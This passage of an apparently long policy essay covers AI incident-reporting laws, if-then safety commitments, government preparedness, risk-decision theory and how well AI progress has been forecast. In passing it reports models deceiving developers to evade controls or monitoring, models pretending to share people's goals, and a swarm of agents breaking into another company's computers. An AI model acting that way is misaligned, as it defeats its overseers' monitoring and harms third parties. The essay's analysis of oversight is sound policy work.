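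The Californian act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights. The second is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

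The European rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk are broader. The AI Act itself requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The detailed deadlines come from a code of practice, which ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as one voluntary way to comply. A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

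| | California | New York | European Union (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
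| Analysis of the cause | Not required by the statute | Not required by the statute | Required by the final report |

California and New York also both give developers 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's general reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but its law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

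act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* breaks down the European deadlines. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the developer's response. Updates follow every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers must also watch for incidents they haven't noticed themselves, by following news reports and research and by giving outsiders a way to contact them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

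### From a report to a repair

A report might prompt the developer to fix its model, officials to warn people at risk or order a change, or legislators to update the law. The European system does the most to connect these responses. Developers must say what they have done and what they recommend authorities do, and the Commission can demand information or recall a model. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) says reporting should allow authorities to take "timely corrective measures".

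California's system relies more on others to act. The emergency office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the act gives it no power to order a repair. A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York requires the same details. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these fines penalize a failure to report and don't get the model fixed.

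Other developers may learn very little. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain Californian incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies sent to legislators may omit trade secrets. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymized, combined information once a year. If a developer discovered an incident just after the first of these publications, it would have to tell the state within 15 days, but the public might wait almost a year for a summary. By then the developer might have released several new models. A detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker, but without one, the operators of a power grid may not know which weakness to repair.

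Older industries have had longer to work on these problems. The 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses case studies of nine safety-critical industries to examine how the United States could design incident reporting for AI. In aviation, international rules make preventing future accidents the sole purpose of an investigation, leaving blame to the courts. The American investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, is independent of the aviation regulator. It sends its own staff to a crash, recovers the flight recorders and publishes its findings. It can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations, and the regulator can require every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair.

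The three AI laws have only part of this. They rely on the developer's account of what happened, and none provides for routine independent investigation. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is close to the aviation principle, but act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. Even with a complete record of a model's actions, investigators can't always explain why it behaved as it did.

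A developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, much faster than airlines can modify a fleet, but it can't recall an open-weight model. A lesson from a plane crash may stay useful for decades because the same type of aircraft keeps flying, while a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within months unless it also applies to the model's successors.

Aviation could learn from crashes because society survived them and could correct the mistakes. Nobody could correct an irreversible loss of control over AI, so any learning would have to come from near misses, which the reporting rules cover least well. If a swarm of agents broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, California would require a report only if the attack injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the act describes. The European rules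 cover near misses, but only in reports on serious incidents that have already occurred.

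## The case for preparing responses in advance

Forecasts and incident reports help only if somebody can act on them. Some people in AI policy think it is too early to choose between halting AI, slowing it and adapting to it, because nobody knows how dangerous it will become. They propose building the capacity for all three now and choosing later. Companies can prepare by promising to respond when AI reaches a stated capability, and governments can acquire the staff, information and legal powers they might need.

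### Paying now to choose later

An earlier version of this idea comes from business strategy. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) describes three postures a company can take toward an uncertain market. It can try to shape the market, adapt to it, or "reserve the right to play", a special form of adapting in which the company makes small investments now so that it is well placed to choose later. For example, a chemical company unsure about a new technology might buy the right to license it within a set period. The company can then expand quickly if the technology works, and loses only what it paid for that right if it doesn't.

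Courtney and colleagues also sort a company's moves by their payoffs in different futures. Big bets bring large gains in some futures and large losses in others. Options cost little and pay well in some futures. No-regrets moves pay off in every future. In AI policy, a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a big bet. Registering advanced chips would be an option, because it would let a government enforce a compute cap if it later wanted one. Protecting model weights from theft comes close to a no-regrets move.

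This posture differs from simply waiting because it requires investment in advance. Courtney and colleagues warn that flexibility can be expensive, that delay gives competitors an opening, and that some small investments only reserve "the right to lose". They also expect the most uncertain markets to become clearer with time, but this is less safe to assume about AI because each new generation of models can raise questions that nobody had asked about the last.

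### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In this version, the planned response is a set of safeguards, and the developer delays release or further development until they are in place.

Karnofsky's main example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. The article leaves the choice of test open, so the trigger below is one of several it suggests:

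| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model could advise someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give them more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
| Trigger | The model answers questions that novices put to human experts during similar but harmless projects about as well as the experts did |
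| Response | The developer releases the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and stores the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | The developer doesn't release or even store such a model, and pauses development when tests suggest that one is close |

The trigger differs from the capability because nobody can test the capability directly, since that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive. Quick tests are more practical, and they are usually easier for a model than guiding a whole project, so a model should pass them before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky suggests acting at that point, which leaves a safety margin. A "red team" checks the response by trying to get past the safeguards, and the developer considers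 them sufficient only if the team fails.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on a conditional promise. Suppose a promise requires tests costing $5 million, plus safeguards costing $100 million if a trigger is reached. Someone who thinks the trigger is 90% likely to be reached expects the promise to cost $95 million, while someone who thinks it is 5% likely expects a cost of $10 million. The skeptic might reject a rule requiring the safeguards immediately but accept this promise, since it would probably require little more than the tests.

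The promise does less to settle other disagreements. Someone who thinks laboratory skill is the real obstacle to making a weapon would object to paying for the safeguards even after the trigger is met. Scher and colleagues would object to waiting for the trigger, because they doubt that tests can catch a dangerous ability in time. Karnofsky accepts that the framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. The framework is also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

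*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* discusses promises people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause development if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. Nobody had made those promises, and researchers may have learned that some of this behavior is less dangerous than it sounded. But any company can make that argument once its own condition for pausing is met, which is a good reason to make the promise hard to revise.

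Early promises may also include an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival without similar safeguards is close to building a stronger model. Such a promise is weakest during a race, when safeguards are most likely to suffer. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, but has since dropped its unilateral commitment. Karnofsky expected that voluntary promises would not be enough and saw them mainly as prototypes for regulation.

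### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, met this threshold. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, described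 in *Safety overview* (2026).

The promise led OpenAI to act on a possibility instead of waiting for proof. The company also accepted new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the safeguards, and it was rewriting the framework while applying it. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be critical, and outsiders have little basis for deciding whether that was long enough.

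*The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a letter that Senator Sanders sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between the first announcement and the release. He quoted their conditional promises and demanded that they pause. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at a critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders thought AI in general had reached the point at which the companies had promised to stop, while OpenAI treated Astra as a problem it could solve with better safeguards. People who agree on a conditional promise can still disagree about whether the condition has been met, and by then the decision is urgent.

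### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid restricting AI heavily for now while preparing to regulate it well. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form this change will take, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. They argue that because the capacity for oversight takes years to build, governments that wait for clear danger would start too late, but that detailed rules written today would probably address the wrong problems. As an example of such rules, they cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

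The first priority is institutions with enough skilled staff. Winter and Bullock propose a permanent legal basis and more money for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and has about a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. They also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

These institutions need information. Developers would publish their safety policies and confidentially send a government agency more sensitive material, such as test results and security measures. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and being followed. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if nobody had broken a law.

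Governments also need the authority to adjust rules as AI changes. Legislators could let an agency define which models a rule covers and update that definition. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, but an agency could have changed it much faster.

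Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They think almost any realistic public expense is worthwhile if it makes the transition to advanced AI slightly more likely to go well, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. But the remaining 5% has to be the chance that the danger is real and that the government can use what it bought in time.

### What the employees' letter asks for

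The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* also asks for preparation. Its signatories, including Amodei, warn that recursive self-improvement may be close. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (Stan, 2026), and the total later reached 1,386.

The letter's signatories turn to government because each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The letter doesn't propose a speed limit, a trigger or a body to make the decision. Nor does it ask any company to slow down now, though ABC13's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies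 are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it that way.

Leaving the details open helped the letter attract signatures. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

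Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this approach hides the danger. In comments quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, officials would close it immediately. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

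In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Samuel Hammond proposes one possible tool, an industry consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. It would share safety practices, fund independent testing and enforce an agreed procedure for coordinated delays. This could give American companies a way to slow down together, but Hammond defers the question of China.

### Whether the response would arrive in time

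An option is worthless if nobody can exercise it before it expires. Suppose a government learns that companies will reach a dangerous capability in six months. These invented figures compare how long it might take to stop them:

| Step | Prepared government | Unprepared government |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the danger | 1 month | 3 months |
| Obtain legal authority | Already has it | 12 months |
| Decide | 1 month | 1 month |
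| Locate the chips and send inspectors | 2 months | 9 months |
| Total | 4 months | 25 months |

The prepared government finishes with two months to spare. But if AI progress then doubles in speed, the six months shrink to three, and even this government is a month late. The employees fear this situation, so their option could expire just when it is needed. Acting on earlier warnings would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

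*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the if-then idea to agreements between countries. It argues that the treaty framework must exist in advance because another breakthrough like the transformer could perhaps bring AI to human level within a few months of training. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty in that time.

The measures Winter and Bullock recommend would help a government confirm the danger and carry out a decision, but would do much less to give it the legal authority to act. Winter and Bullock do not ask for broader emergency powers, so an agency might know exactly which training run to stop and still have to wait for Congress, which they note passed only 27 laws in 2023.

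### The danger of standing powers

Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They point to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, the government might need to take the same actions, such as cutting a company out of supply chains or forcing it to modify a model.

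Their main reply is that much of what they propose creates little power that could be abused. An agency that is very good at testing models can't do much harm with that skill alone. For the rest, they rely on oversight by elected officials, including the White House. That oversight offers little protection if the White House is responsible for the abuse. A comment below the shorter statement by Bullock (2026) adds that the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission in June, which makes it harder to build an expert regulator that a president can't control.

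But withholding a specific power from the government doesn't guarantee restraint, because the government may stretch the powers it already has. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

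A law passed in advance could require a stated trigger, let companies appeal to a court, and end each order after a short period unless Congress renewed it. Emergency changes lapse in a similar way under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Such a power would also be less extraordinary, by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, than an improvised executive order. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Such a law could supply the authority that Winter and Bullock leave out, but without firm limits it would also create the danger they were trying to avoid.

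## What the choice between stances depends on

A government that has prepared several responses still has to choose among them, and it can't prepare them all equally well. Risk researchers have debated the same choice for industrial chemicals, nuclear power and water supplies, mostly without AI in mind. Their research identifies the conditions under which each stance tends to work, rather than favoring one everywhere.

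### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky divided safety strategies into anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, and resilience, which relies on recovering from harm and learning from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. They think people often cannot know all this. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it depends on a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organizations, that people can use on unexpected problems.

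Anticipation isn't the same as steering. An operator who hardens a power grid against a forecast attack is anticipating, but leaves the AI unchanged.

Prevention also uses up wealth that would have made people safer in other ways, and its supporters can overlook this. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate may exaggerate the benefit of income, since poor health also makes people poorer. But the general point strengthens the objection that a halt would give up AI's benefits.

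An AI-assisted attack on a power grid partly meets the three conditions. Blackouts are a familiar harm, tests give a rough idea of when attackers might have the skill, and patching and backup power are known to help. Loss of control meets the conditions much less well, because estimates of its probability vary enormously and researchers disagree about whether any remedy would work. By this test, anticipation is weakest against loss of control, which is the harm that supporters of a halt fear most.

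But resilience is weak there too, because the loss could be permanent. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually better but accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Resilience can be the better strategy in most cases and still be wrong for the few harms that are irreversible.

Some people favor resilience, which means keeping a system working or helping it recover, especially for threats that are unknown or impossible to quantify. Baum (2018) gives the example of refuges, which could protect some people through many kinds of global catastrophe, including kinds nobody has imagined. But *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds resilience about as suitable for such threats as the "risk" approach, which tries to make losses less likely or smaller.

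Baum argues that people almost always know something about a threat. During the Black Death, Venetians did not know that a bacterium caused the disease, but they could see that something was spreading it, and they quarantined incoming ships. This reduced the risk and made the city more resilient. If a threat were completely unknown, people could not use either approach to decide what to do about it.

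Baum's other examples are superintelligent AI and powerful extraterrestrials. Little could make humanity resilient to something vastly more powerful than itself, so reducing the probability of either threat may be more effective. A refuge might save people from a pandemic that somebody created with AI, but it would be much less use against a superintelligence searching for them. Baum's argument depends on this large gap in power, so it offers little guidance on AI that causes serious damage but that people can still shut down.

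### When to act on a prediction

Policy analysts often "predict then act", settling on a best estimate of the future and then looking for the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, say this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may reach gridlock because they argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or they may become overconfident in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

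Their alternative is robust decision making, which starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test the plan under hundreds of assumptions, find the conditions that make it fail, and change it so that it works in more of them. The method is designed for deep uncertainty. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) defines this as a situation where people don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to.

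One of their examples is a water agency in Southern California that wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which happened in about 120 of them. Most failures occurred when three conditions that were each manageable alone came together: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

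The agency could cut the failures to about 30 without changing its initial actions, by checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and acting if the gap passed a preset limit. Adding more water recycling and storage in the near term reduced the number to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan, since they didn't have to accept a forecast.

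AI policy lacks two things that helped the water agency. Analysts could simulate the region's water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how society would respond to much stronger AI. Water shortages also develop slowly enough that checks every five years can catch them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, even annual assessments would be too slow.

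Sarma and colleagues still recommend something similar. They would use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, and set observable triggers for revising the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. They would also vary the timing by subject, letting governments adjust employment policy after they see jobs disappearing, but basing security measures on what AI can do and whether that gives attackers an advantage. This seems right, because a government that reacts late to early job losses can usually still help the people affected.

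For harms with a point of no return, a study of lake pollution is a closer comparison than the water plan. Past a certain level of pollution, which nobody knows in advance, algae can take over a lake, perhaps permanently. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple simulation to compare several ways of deciding how much pollution to allow. It finds that robust strategies may be preferable to the best choice for a single forecast when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. A government that can only ban AI development or leave it alone has too few options to build a robust strategy, which is a good reason to develop intermediate measures, such as input limits and wait times, before anyone needs them.

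Uncertainty about the threshold can also make cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments, designed to resemble climate negotiations, in which a group can avoid a catastrophe if its members contribute enough. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Governments negotiating over AI have far more at stake than players in an experiment, and can monitor each other. But if they behave at all similarly, a poor forecast may lead them to set a compute cap at the wrong level, or even prevent them from agreeing on one.

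Mengesha would extend if-then commitments beyond AI developers. Cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would also tell a public registry how they plan to respond to a set of scenarios, and the registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

### Control is easiest before anyone knows what to control

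In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the pollution and other problems they would cause. Now that the problems are obvious, cars are very hard to change.

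A technology gets harder to control partly because other technologies come to depend on it. People and institutions also adjust their behavior around it, and those who benefit defend it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes. If hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI agents, a government will find it much harder to order a halt than it would today.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. By this standard, keeping a model on the developer's own servers is better than publishing its weights. Genus and Stirling list features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies, including large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure, all of which frontier AI has. Collingridge also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals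 concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring others.

The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that judging how much flexibility is worth paying for requires some ability to predict. Mistakes will certainly happen, but if they are rare or trivial, expensive precautions are a waste. For example, someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it.

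Croy concludes that prediction is a matter of degree. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of gasoline cars. Current AI falls between these cases, since evaluators can measure its hacking skill but can't predict how a society full of AI agents would behave. The practical difficulty is acting after the evidence is good enough but before control becomes too weak. For some dangerous abilities, that period may be no longer than Toner's adaptation buffer.

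### Three questions about a harm

Most of this theory comes down to three questions, which are more useful when asked about a particular harm than about AI in general:

- Can anyone forecast it well enough to act?
- Can anyone control the AI that would cause it?
- Could society recover from it?

Forecasting and control need separate questions because people can have one without the other, as Wiltbank and colleagues found in business strategy. The question about recovery matters most to the case for adapting, which depends on people surviving the harm and being able to repair much of the damage.

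AI-written fraud is a good candidate for adapting. Criminals can already download capable models, which makes control difficult, but banks can refund victims and improve their checks. Steering would be worth trying against a permanent AI takeover, even with a poor forecast, if it could work. If it couldn't, none of the three stances would help much, and finding better means of control would be more useful than refining the forecast.

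### A small model

The trade-offs are easier to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented for illustration, and costs and harms share the same unit. Without any action, the expected loss from AI is 10. Three policies could reduce it:

- **Permanent brake.** It costs 3 and halves the loss, so the total is 3 + 5 = 8.
- **Adaptation.** It costs 1 and removes 80% of the recoverable harm. If a share r of the harm is recoverable, the total is 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.8r), or 11 − 8r.
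- **Forecast-based brake.** A government slows AI only during the period when a forecast places the danger. Because this brake is shorter, it costs 1. If the forecast is right, it halves the loss, for a total of 6. If the forecast is wrong, the brake comes at the wrong time and does nothing, for a total of 11.

If 90% of the harm is recoverable, adaptation reduces the total to 3.8, less than half the permanent brake's total. If only 10% is recoverable, the total is 10.2, slightly worse than doing nothing. Adaptation beats the permanent brake when more than 37.5% of the harm is recoverable. People who agree about everything else can therefore prefer opposite policies if one is thinking of a largely recoverable harm, such as fraud, and the other is thinking of extinction.

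If p is the chance that the forecast is right, the expected total for the forecast-based brake is 11 − 5p, which is less than the permanent brake's 8 only if p is above 60%. The required accuracy rises with the expected loss. If the expected loss were 100 and nothing else changed, the permanent brake would total 53 and the forecast-based one 101 − 50p, so the forecast would have to be right more than 96% of the time. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for a forecast. If the expected loss were only 4, the permanent brake would total 5, so it would be better to have no brake.

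With the same figures, robust decision making can lead to a different choice than predict-then-act. The table gives the total for each policy and for two combinations in four futures, calculated on the assumption that adaptation removes the same share of whatever harm remains after a brake. A policy's "regret" in a given future is its total minus the lowest total in that future, and the last column gives its largest regret across the four.

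| Policy | 90% recoverable, forecast right | 90% recoverable, forecast wrong | 10% recoverable, forecast right | 10% recoverable, forecast wrong | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent brake | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Adaptation | 3.8 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Forecast-based brake | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Permanent brake and adaptation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7 | 2.6 |
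| Forecast-based brake and adaptation | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Someone who considers the four futures equally likely would choose the forecast-based brake with adaptation, which has the lowest average. Someone who has no idea how likely they are and wants to avoid a large mistake might choose the permanent brake with adaptation. That policy is never more than 2.6 worse than the best one, though it isn't the best in any of the four futures. The two people can agree on every number in the table except the probabilities, which the second person doesn't assign.

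### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a brake works. If some developers ignored it or moved abroad, it would remove less than half of the loss. A permanent brake that removed less than 30% would be worse than doing nothing, and a national pause might fall below that threshold even if an international one would not.

An expected loss also leaves out how the harm is distributed across possible outcomes. A certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected value, but many people would give up more to avoid the second, particularly if it meant extinction. Others would object to basing policy on a tiny, disputed probability, and the model gives no way to settle that disagreement.

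It also treats all wrong forecasts alike. Missing a real danger may lead to deaths, while a false alarm mainly wastes time and money. But repeated false alarms damage the forecasters' credibility and, as Mengesha notes, create pressure to relax the standards. After acting on several false alarms, a government may be unable to act on the next warning.

The policies would also affect each other. A brake gives hospitals and grid operators longer to prepare, so adaptation might then remove more than 80% of the recoverable harm. But adaptation could lead developers to take more risks because society seems better protected. The risk-policy organization IRGC (2018) lists as a possible drawback of resilience that it may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. If the added risk-taking raised the expected loss from 10 to 15, the total for adaptation would rise from 3.8 to 5.2 with 90% of the harm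 recoverable, and from 10.2 to 14.8 with 10%.

Finally, the model covers a single decision that is never revisited. Real governments can change course, which is how the water agency avoided most of its failures, but some choices are easier to reverse than others. A government can remove an unnecessary brake, though it can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime, and the powers it created might outlast the brake. It can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. This favors braking early when a decision about AI can't be undone, even if the forecast is less accurate than the 60% in the example.

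## How well AI progress has been forecast

In the small model, a brake timed by a forecast beat a permanent one only if the forecast was right more than 60% of the time. The accuracy of AI forecasts varies too much by question to give a single figure. The State of AI Report comes closest to one by grading its own predictions for the following year. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. But a publisher that chooses what to predict can raise its score by making easy predictions. Tournaments and panels are better evidence because many people answer the same questions. In most of them, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance.

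### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

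| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a math benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, since anyone who underestimated language models would have missed on every row. The Olympiad result should also count for less. A question about when something will happen can be settled early only if it happens early, so the first questions settled make forecasters look too slow. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, and forecasters underestimated progress on those too.

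The participants were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm. Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate significantly with views about existential risk, so the results can't be used to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

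### One-year forecasts and the expert panel

People who already expected fast AI progress made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
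|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
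| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high". OpenAI did raise it, but the answer to that question depended on the company's own judgment.

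The institute's current panel has done worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

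In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of a set of difficult programming problems AI would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, by solving 5 of the 15 problems. With so few problems, luck may have played a part, but it is unlikely to explain an error of five years.

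Todd, a panel member who also underestimated progress in math, suggests two reasons for the underestimates. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many people expected it to return to the older trend. People also misjudge how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors concern original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. People had solved only one of the seven since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000.

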